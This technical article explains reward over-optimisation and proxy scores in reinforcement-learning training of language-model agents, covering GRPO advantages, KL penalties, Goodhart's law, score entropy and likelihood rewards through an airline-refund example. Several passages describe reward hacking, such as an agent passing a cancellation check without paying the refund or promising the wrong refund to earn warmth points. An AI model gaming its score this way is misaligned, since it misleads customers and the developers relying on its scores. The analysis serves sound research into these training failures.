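# Reward over-optimisation and proxy scores in training language-model agents

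## What an agent learns from when it is trained on a score

Reward over-optimisation is a training failure in which a model's score keeps rising while the work that the score is meant to measure gets worse. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and agents, which are language models that act over several steps to complete a task, for instance by calling tools or using a website.

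It is usually impractical to measure what developers want from an agent on every practice run, so they train it on a proxy score, which is easier to measure and, at least at first, rises and falls with what they want. True success is what they want, measured by a check or a judge that training does not use.

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle cancellations. A customer writes that she cannot fly and asks for a refund. In about twelve steps, the agent has to find the booking, read the fare rules, work out the refund, cancel the flight, start the payment and write to the customer. The ticket cost $240 and the fare carries a $60 cancellation fee, so the right refund is $180. The airline also has a reference transcript, a complete record of an experienced employee handling the same request correctly.

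### From a number to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Researchers call this distribution a policy, and they also use that word for the model being trained. After reading the fare rules, the airline's agent might subtract the fee with probability 0.7 and forget it with probability 0.3. One complete run, from the customer's message to the agent's reply, is an attempt (papers also say episode, rollout or trajectory). Because the model draws tokens at random, the same request produces different attempts, some better than others, and training depends on that variation.

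The usual way to exploit it is a policy-gradient update. For every token in an attempt, the training software works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more likely. It multiplies this change by a number for how good the attempt was, and then moves the parameters a little way in the resulting direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) condenses the method into one line:

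change in parameters ∝ (how good it was) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

A positive number makes the agent's choices more likely next time and a negative number makes them less likely. The calculation leaves out the replies of the airline's booking system because their probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters. Training code has to leave out such text too. For example, *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains an agent to use a search engine, updates the model only on tokens that the model wrote and masks out the text that the search engine returned.

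The agent never reads its score, which only scales how much training changes the likelihood of actions the agent has already taken. If none of its attempts opens the fare rules, no score, however well designed, can directly reinforce opening them.

When updates are multiplied by raw scores between 0 and 1, even bad attempts are reinforced, and noise obscures the learning signal. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what an attempt at the task normally scores, makes individual updates much less erratic without changing their average direction. The result is called the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from an additional model that learns to predict scores and is typically about as large as the policy itself.

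### One group of eight attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way to get a baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers have since used widely to train models on reasoning tasks. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of each attempt is then

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

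Suppose the airline's agent tries the cancellation eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean score is 0.25, the variance is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure an advantage of about −0.58.

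Every token in an attempt receives the same number. Suppose one of the six failures carried out the first ten steps perfectly and then forgot the $60 fee. All of its tokens get −0.58, so the update makes the ten good steps less likely too. If one of the successes included a pointless check of the baggage policy, the tokens for that check get +1.73. Training separates good steps from bad ones only over many groups, as good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures.

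*OR Else* (2026) cautions that the quality of the advantage estimate depends on the size of the group, the diversity of its scores and the convention for computing the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, as many statistics packages do, changes the advantages above to +1.62 and −0.54. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, using the original divisor of eight. If all eight had failed or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

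Developers have modified the recipe accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind the open model Olmo 3 discards groups whose scores are all alike and replaces them with new ones. The team also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates advantages on tasks that are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Without that division, the advantages in our group of eight would be +0.75 and −0.25. The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token of a 6,000-token failure is penalised a third as much as each token of a 2,000-token failure. A later variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias towards long failures.

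### How far the policy has moved

Training changes the agent gradually, and it helps to have a measure of how much it has changed. The point of comparison is the starting policy, a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning (papers often call it the reference policy). The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = average of [log P(text under the trained policy) − log P(text under the starting policy)]

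The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the trained and starting policies are identical. If each text that the agent now writes is ten times as likely as it was under the starting policy, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Because the divergence is an average over texts that the trained policy writes, it rises steeply when the agent starts writing things that the starting policy almost never wrote.

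Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate that drawing 1,000 answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score amounts to a divergence of about 6 nats. They also point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting any score, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

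Many developers add a penalty during training, so that the agent maximises its score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiplier of 0.04. Olmo 3 and Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, were trained without the penalty.

### The proxy score and what it stands for

Suppose the airline's score comes from a short program that returns 1 if the database shows the flight as cancelled. An agent that cancels the flight scores 1 whether it tells the customer to expect $180 or promises her $240. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression: the designers care about many things, but the score is a single number, so very different behaviours get the same value. They say this also applies to rule-based checks, which developers often assume are safe from gaming. A program that tests only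 the final state is objective but narrow, and an agent can reach the right final state by guesswork or by misusing a tool.

A gap between score and aim need not matter much if the two move together, but training can break the link. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1984 that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, blunter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, under this law, raising the proxy score should improve true performance until the correlation between the two breaks down, after which further training should make true performance worse.

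An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with three possible messages to the customer. The starting policy writes a plain, correct message 49% of the time (true quality 0.9), a correct but vague one 49% of the time (quality 0.6), and a gushing one that promises the wrong refund 2% of the time (quality 0.4). The proxy score gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to warmth. If the gushing message has a warmth score of 1 and the other two have 0, the proxy scores are 0.54 for the plain message, 0.36 for the vague one and 0.64 for the gushing one.

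Training then maximises the policy's average score minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each message's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from its starting probabilities to raise its score.

| Policy | Plain / vague / gushing | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | KL from start (nats) |
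|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Light training (λ = 0.1) | 78% / 13% / 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Hard training (λ = 0.02) | 14% / 0% / 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

Light training helps, mostly by replacing vague messages with plain ones. Heavy training makes the agent much worse, even though the mean proxy score rises throughout training. An ordinary check of the score would have given little warning, because proxy score and true quality have a correlation of about 0.82 across messages from the starting policy. The correlation is this high because the starting policy hardly ever produces the one message on which the two disagree badly.

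### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Researchers often use these two terms interchangeably, and Wang and colleagues list them among several "synonymous or closely related concepts". They are worth distinguishing because each requires different evidence.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while true success falls. Nobody can detect it from a single transcript, or from the proxy score alone. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, even on new examples, and that the fault lies in what the score measures. Testing the airline's agent on new customers will therefore not expose the problem if the same program grades the results.

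Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the agent a high score without doing the task as intended. It can appear in a single attempt, for example when the agent marks the booking as cancelled but never starts the payment. The table above shows that an agent can start learning a hack before over-optimisation begins. Under light training, the share of gushing messages has already grown from 2% to 9%, but average true quality is still rising.

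Some researchers define reward hacking by average performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective under some base policy. A policy optimised for that proxy is reward hacking if its true performance falls below the base policy's. By that test, the hard-trained agent is hacking, since its true performance is 0.47 against the base policy's 0.74, and the lightly trained agent is not. The definition sets a clear threshold, but someone who waits for an agent to cross it will miss hacks that are still rare.

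### Kinds of score

Designers can choose from four main kinds of score. A pass/fail check applies a fixed rule, such as a database query that returns 1 if the flight shows as cancelled and the payment is $180. A likelihood score is the probability that a language model assigns to a known good answer, such as the employee's closing message, given what the agent has found out so far. A similarity score measures how closely an attempt matches the reference transcript, using shared words, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or another language model's rating. Developers train a reward model on human or machine judgements, and it then outputs a score for any new attempt.

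Anyone choosing a score for training an agent should ask whether it gives the agent enough information to learn from. A single pass or fail at the end of twelve steps carries at most one bit and does not identify which step went wrong. They should also ask whether a high score still means the same thing after the agent has been trained to raise it. A scorer that ranks the starting policy's attempts correctly has been shown to work only on those attempts, and training is meant to make the agent produce different ones.

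## How much a single number can tell the agent

The airline's agent earns a 1 or a 0 after twelve steps of reading, calculating and writing. The less predictable that score is, the more the agent can learn from it. If the agent almost always fails, another failure adds very little information. Designers can estimate how predictable the score is before training by running the starting policy on a sample of tasks and looking at the results.

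### Counting the bits in a score

Information theory measures unpredictability as entropy. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. For a pass/fail score with success rate p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail score carries at most one bit on average, which happens when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, a success carries 3.3 bits, but only about one attempt in ten succeeds. Each failure carries about 0.15 bits, so the average is 0.47 bits. At a 1% success rate, the average falls to 0.08 bits.

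A finer scale slightly raises the maximum information a score can carry. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all ten scores are equally common. Suppose the airline uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score attempts, and it gives a 7 to 45% of attempts, an 8 to another 45% and a 6 to the rest. Each score then carries about 1.4 bits on average.

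Entropy also includes noise. A judge that tossed a coin would produce one bit per attempt and teach the agent nothing. If the agent succeeds half the time and the checking program gets one verdict in ten wrong, each verdict still has an entropy of one bit but carries only 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information about whether the attempt succeeded.

### Groups that all score alike

GRPO needs at least one success and one failure in each group. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

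| Success rate on the task | Entropy of one score (bits) | Chance that all eight score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

The table is symmetrical: a task that the agent solves 90% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 10% of the time. When all eight scores are the same, every advantage is zero, and the airline has paid for eight attempts that teach the agent nothing. (A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back towards the starting policy.)

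The waste grows during training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of tasks with a perfect success rate kept rising as the model improved. Fewer groups in each batch contributed to the update, which became smaller and noisier. Larger groups help with moderately hard tasks. If the success rate is 10%, increasing the group size from eight attempts to sixteen, the size used in *DAPO*, reduces the chance that all attempts get the same score from 43% to 19%. If the success rate is 1%, the chance only drops from 92% to 85%.

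A trial run before training can therefore be simple. The airline could take a hundred requests, run the starting policy eight times on each, and count the groups that contain both a success and a failure. It should look at the success rate on each task because the overall average can mislead. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has an average of 50%, but none of its groups contains both a success and a failure. Something similar happens in practice. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems after removing the ones it found easy. In their baseline run, all eight attempts still received the same score in 51.3% of groups, and only 6.2% of groups had four successes and four failures.

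An agent that fails a task eight times in a row may still be able to solve it. An agent with a 31% success rate will fail eight attempts in a row about 5% of the time. With a 1% success rate, it would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

### One number for twelve steps

Even a well-balanced group doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If one of the agent's twelve steps was a mistake, and each is equally likely to be the one, identifying it takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, while a pass/fail score carries at most one bit.

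GRPO relies on many attempts to make up for how little a single score tells the agent. Suppose that one attempt in four succeeds, that the agent subtracts the $60 fee in 70% of attempts, and that no attempt succeeds without this step. Attempts that subtract the fee then succeed about 36% of the time, 11 points above average. Suppose also that the agent sometimes checks the baggage policy needlessly, and that these attempts succeed 25% of the time, exactly the average. Over many attempts, training makes subtracting the fee more likely and leaves the baggage check roughly as frequent as before. But it takes about eighty attempts that subtract the fee before the 11-point gap is twice its standard error. Within any one group of eight, attempts with the baggage check can easily succeed more often than average by chance.

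More detailed feedback can shorten this search. A process reward model scores each step, a teacher model can score every token, and a written comment can name the mistake.

Repetition can fail altogether when a step raises the reward only if the agent handles a later step well. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to ask informative questions and revise their views using the answers before they can solve a task. If an agent ignores the answers, a good question brings no more reward than a bad one, so training doesn't reinforce good questions. The agent then gets few useful answers from which to learn how to revise its view. Zou and colleagues call this trap information self-locking.

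One of their tests was MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient and then picks a diagnosis. During training the reward rose, but the agent's questions did not uncover more new facts per turn. The researchers then replaced all of the patient's answers with "Unknown":

| | With the patient's answers | With every answer "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 |
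| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 |

Training raised the score by almost 20 points with the interview answers and by 25 points without them. The agent had become better at guessing from the opening description and depended less on the interview, but the reward alone would have shown only steady improvement.

To test the explanation, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions fixed but had a stronger model or a hand-written rule update the diagnosis from the answers. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward, which showed that the agent's poor use of the answers had hidden the value of asking. Their remedy uses easily computed local signals, such as whether a question drew out a new fact, to shift advantage within an attempt from unhelpful steps to helpful ones, without changing the outcome reward. Across nine tasks, the largest gain in final performance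 was 60 points, and typical gains were smaller.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A learned score can have a milder form of the problem of all-alike groups, even though scores on a continuous scale almost never tie exactly. Suppose a reward model gives 0.90 to the airline's plain, correct message, 0.89 to the vague one and 0.88 to the one that promises the wrong refund. The ranking is perfect, but a method that uses the raw differences gets advantages of about 0.01 and hardly changes the agent.

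Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how far apart it places the outputs that the policy is likely to write for a given prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Score variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs. It therefore depends only on the distances between scores, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. For a pass/fail score with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. Very hard tasks and reward models that give outputs nearly equal scores both slow training because the variance is low.

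Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward, whether true or proxy, by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it is ten times higher when the variance is a thousand times smaller. The proof shows that low variance makes the update small and also keeps it from growing quickly during training, so the policy can't soon leave the flat region where it starts.

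A second theorem shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The slow one ranks all outputs correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores one good output far above the rest and gets most of the other rankings wrong. A third theorem shows that the reward model that works better for one starting policy can work worse for another, because reward variance depends on what the policy tends to write. The second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, and the whole analysis assumes exact updates in very small steps.

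Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also built a scorer by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts. It still ranked the outputs for each prompt perfectly, but on those prompts the differences between scores were much smaller.

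| Scorer | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's outputs | 66% | 0.630 |
| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 59% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 100% | 0.111 |

The low-variance scorer raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of scorers, one of which the researchers built to make their point, so the negative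 correlation with accuracy may not hold generally.

Although variance sets the speed of training, accuracy still matters because it determines whether the policy moves in a useful direction. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment, with published reward models, training on the model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in that model's own score but, because the model was inaccurate, not the largest rise in true reward.

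### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a small gap between scores can produce as large an update as a wide one. Suppose two of eight attempts score 0.90 and six score 0.89. The standard deviation is 0.0043, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0.

Razin and colleagues normalised each reward model's scores by a single constant across all prompts, so scores on the prompts where they had been shrunk stayed a thousand times smaller than the others. GRPO divides scores separately for each prompt, which would cancel almost all of the shrinkage, so their clearest demonstration probably wouldn't carry over to GRPO. They ran GRPO in the experiment with published reward models, but not in the one with shrunken scores.

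Division can't separate real differences from noise, however. Suppose an LLM judge's scores for the same attempt vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the group above, less than 5% of the variance in scores would then reflect real differences between attempts. Division scales up both signal and noise by a factor of about fifty, giving the group as much weight in the batch as one in which two attempts clearly succeeded and six clearly failed. Without division, its tiny advantages would have had little effect. Even if all eight attempts are equally good, the noise alone produces full-sized advantages.

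Razin and colleagues raise a related concern about multiplying all scores by a constant. When variance is low, noise can dominate an update estimated from a few samples, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change their findings. Their work is indirect evidence about GRPO because the noise they describe comes from sampling outputs rather than from a judge's scoring.

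Before training with an LLM judge, the airline can have the judge score each attempt from the trial run twice. If the two scores for the same attempt differ about as much as scores for different attempts in the same group, most of what GRPO would amplify is noise. Averaging four scores per attempt cuts the variance of that noise to a quarter. The test doesn't work for a typical reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time. The model's mistakes repeat from group to group, so training accumulates them instead of averaging them out.

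### The dispute over reinforcement learning's efficiency

If a long attempt yields at most one bit, reinforcement learning looks like a very inefficient way to learn. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and gets the correct answer for every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but the model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates the actual yield at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

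Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens before they get a score, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, Ord starts from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of those tokens. By that estimate, a pass/fail score at the end of such a task supplies less than one bit per million generated tokens, roughly a millionth of what pre-training supplies for the same computation.

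Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn far less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Bits also differ in value, because whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant and the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. He suspects that the low information yield makes learning narrow, so that models improve a great deal on the tasks they train on and much less on others.

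Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly even though the reward supplies few bits per token. *DAPO* raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from almost zero to 50%, using only a rule that checked the final answer and a penalty for excessive length. One explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training concern details of wording that have little to do with completing a task, whereas every bit of a correct pass/fail score concerns the result. A pre-trained model also has most of the necessary skills already, so it may need only a small correction, which takes few bits. If so, reinforcement learning should work well on a model that sometimes succeeds and very badly on one that starts from scratch.

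Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument more precise in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A group of k attempts at a problem yields at most k × H(p) useful bits. The text of the attempts contains far more information, but without the scores it gives no guidance on how to improve. They argue that the scores keep the useful signal "cleanly separated from noise". Features that help the model succeed correlate with high scores and irrelevant features don't, so over fresh attempts the useful signal accumulates and the noise cancels out. A model that imitates worked solutions has no scores to separate the two, so it has to learn the incidental wording along with the method.

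If that is right, reinforcement learning should need much smaller changes to a model than imitation does. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only a handful of added parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| | Before training | 13 trained parameters | 120 trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 91% | 95% |
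| Imitating worked solutions | 76% | 83% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes. How much they helped depends on the baseline. In a second set-up, the paper lists a starting accuracy of 88.2% for the same model on the same test, and against that baseline thirteen parameters added only 3.6 points. Across six mathematics tests, though, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every scale, and they acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The experiment shows that a capable model may need to change very little to do better at familiar mathematics, but not that an agent could learn an unfamiliar job with so small a change.

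The argument also depends on the score being accurate. If gushing messages earn undeserved points, gushing correlates with high scores as reliably as a correct refund does, so repeated sampling reinforces both.

A separate objection concerns the value of feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total scores needn't be much harder, statistically, than learning from a score for every step. Their method starts from a collection of attempts with only total scores. It looks for a function that gives each step its own score, such that the step scores add up as closely as possible to the known totals. It then uses those estimates in place of the missing step feedback. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most proportional to

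H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate score functions ÷ δ) ÷ number of attempts)

Here H is the number of steps (no longer entropy), δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. For each pair of situation and action, coverage is how often the new policy reaches the pair divided by how often the policy that collected the data reached it, and C is the largest of these ratios. The guarantee that the final policy is good requires C to be small for every policy that the algorithm might choose, and it assumes that the correct step scores are among the candidates.

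Whether total scores are enough depends heavily on the coverage condition. Suppose the agent faces twelve two-way choices and the starting policy gets each one right half the time. Only one complete attempt in 4,096 is perfect. But if each choice arises regardless of the earlier ones, every correct action appears in half of the data and C for a perfect policy is only 2, so total scores can be enough. If the description of the situation has to include the whole conversation so far, as it strictly does for a language model, the last correct action appears only in perfect attempts and C is 4,096. Keeping C low requires that different conversations lead to situations the agent can treat as the same, such as an identical booking with the same fare rules.

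"Not much harder" can still mean a large practical difference. With twelve steps, H^(3/2) is about 42. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, making up for a factor of 42 would take about 1,700 times as many attempts. This is a worst-case bound, and learning from step scores also gets harder as the number of steps grows. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the learning algorithms in use.

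Much of the disagreement arises because each side measures something different. Ord counts bits per generated token, which measures how efficiently training uses computation. Morris and colleagues look at how much a model has to store in order to improve. Jia and colleagues count attempts, regardless of how many tokens each one takes. A training method can use a lot of computation per bit, need few bits, and lose little by being scored only at the end of each attempt. None of this helps with a task that the starting policy never solves, because the scores have zero entropy, no feature of the attempts correlates with success, and C is infinite.

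### Steering tasks towards middling success rates

Developers try to focus attempts on tasks where scores are least predictable. The simplest method is to replace groups of attempts that all get the same score with new groups, as the Olmo 3 team does. *DAPO* introduced this filter under the name dynamic sampling. Adding it as the last of several changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain in the series. Because the changes were cumulative, the eight points may partly reflect how the filter combined with the earlier ones. The model also reached a given score with less training, despite the extra attempts.

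*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after its peak at around step 75 and required more computation per step. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only poor ones to compare. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or discards whole groups of answers, so the finding may concern a different version of the method.

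*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the more basic objection that, with a fixed number of attempts per task, hard tasks almost always produce groups in which every attempt gets the same score. The filter therefore discards the tasks the agent could learn most from and concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty. The paper proposes varying the number of attempts by task, so that hard tasks get enough to produce a success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the advantage of the rare correct answers on hard tasks.

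Zhu and colleagues change the difficulty of the tasks. When one or two of eight attempts succeed, their software replays the opening steps of a successful attempt and lets the agent continue from there, which makes the task easier. When six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed attempt, and the agent has to recover from the mistakes. The software adjusts how much it replays to keep the success rate near 50%, and it updates the model only on the new steps. For the airline, this might mean starting the agent after it has found the booking and read the fare rules, so that it practises the refund calculation in all eight attempts.

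In tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method let a 14-billion-parameter model reach the baseline's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 173 hours instead of 268. The scores are averaged over eight evaluations of each model, but not over several independent training runs, so it is unclear how much the speed-up would vary by chance. The method also needs an environment that behaves the same way when the software replays the saved steps, so it would have trouble with a booking system in which seats sell out between attempts.

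Mixed groups help training, but having more of them doesn't always make it faster. On mathematics problems, a version that always replayed half of the earlier attempt kept more mixed groups per step than the adjustable version (85 against 80), but took 131 steps rather than 110 to reach its best training score. Its groups were more often lopsided. In a group of eight attempts, four successes give sixteen pairings of a success with a failure, while one success gives only seven. Zhu and colleagues also show that the total size of the advantages peaks at an even split for methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so the squared advantages of eight attempts add up to eight in every mixed group, whether one attempt succeeded or four.

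They describe a 50% success rate as a target for the strength of the training signal, and don't claim that it is the best difficulty for everything an agent has to learn. A 50% success rate also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. If the airline's agent finds a way to pass the check without paying the refund, and this works half the time, each attempt yields a full bit of information, and training reinforces the trick as efficiently as it would reinforce paying the refund.

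## Scoring by likelihood and log-likelihood ratio

When all eight attempts in a group fail, a pass/fail check gives the agent nothing to learn from. A likelihood score can still rank those attempts, because it measures how probable a known good answer is after each one. The airline needs only a reference answer and a language model, not a checking program. The model processes the answer once, and the software records the probability the model assigned to each token.

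Researchers use terms such as "likelihood reward" and "log-ratio reward" for several scores that compare different things:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | log P(reference answer given task and reasoning) | How well the agent's reasoning leads to the known answer |
| Likelihood gain | log P(reference answer given task and reasoning) − log P(reference answer given task alone) | How much the reasoning helped |
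| Implicit reward | λ × [log P(attempt under a trained model) − log P(attempt under the starting policy)] | What training has made the model favour |
| Teacher ratio | log P(token under a teacher model) − log P(token under the agent), for each token | Whether a stronger model would have been more likely to write that token |

Answer likelihood and likelihood gain are computed on a reference answer, while the implicit reward and the teacher ratio use the agent's own text and so don't require a reference answer.

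The likelihood gain corrects for answers that are easy to guess. If the employee's closing message was "Have a nice day", it will be probable whatever the agent's reasoning was. Within a group, the correction changes very little. All eight attempts at a task share the same log-likelihood without reasoning, so subtracting it shifts their scores equally, and GRPO cancels any equal shift when it subtracts the group mean. The gain matters when someone compares scores across tasks or treats a score below zero as a sign that the reasoning did harm. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) mentions a related reward by Gurung and Lapata that uses the text that comes next in a book as the reference answer, so unlabelled books can serve as training data for reasoning.

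Training on the teacher ratio is called on-policy distillation. The agent makes an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each token the agent wrote. At the refund calculation, the airline's agent writes $180 with probability 0.7 and $240 with probability 0.3. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the reward is log(0.99/0.7) = +0.35 for writing $180 and log(0.01/0.3) = −3.40 for writing $240. The agent gets a separate reward at the token where it went wrong, instead of one reward for all twelve steps.

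This score averages −0.78 over the agent's own choices, which is the negative of the KL divergence of the agent from the teacher. The average can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the agent's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Hard training therefore has a natural end point, but an agent that reaches it also reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

### One answer, token by token

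Suppose the airline's reference answer is "cancelled with partial refund", and each word is one token. Before any reasoning, the model rates a full refund as more likely and gives "partial" a probability of only 0.1. Once the agent has worked out the fee, the probability of "partial" rises to 0.5. The table also shows two other attempts. One reaches the right conclusion but calls the refund "reduced", so the model gives that word a high probability and "partial" a probability of only 0.001. The other omits the fee.

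| | cancelled | with | partial | refund | Log-likelihood | Likelihood gain | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.13 | +2.60 | 0.775 |
| Correct, but worded "reduced" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.9 | −7.34 | −3.61 | 0.65 |
| Forgets the fee | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −3.43 | +0.30 | 0.66 |

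The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so a single token can dominate it. Changing one word turns a gain of 2.60 into a loss of 3.61, even though the agent reached the same conclusion. The mean probability falls only from 0.775 to 0.65. A log score can also fall much further than it can rise. Raising the probability of "partial" from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.69, while lowering it to 0.001 subtracts 6.2, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

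This lopsidedness distorts the comparison within a group. Take eight attempts, of which four reason correctly, three forget the fee and one writes "reduced". GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Score | Correct (4) | Forgets the fee (3) | "Reduced" (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | +0.81 | −0.33 | −2.25 |
| Mean probability | +1.00 | −0.95 | −1.16 |

The log score puts most of the penalty on the harmless synonym and little on the real mistake, forgetting the fee. The mean probability penalises the two almost equally, but it still ranks the synonym slightly below the mistake because neither score accounts for "reduced" and "partial" meaning the same thing here.

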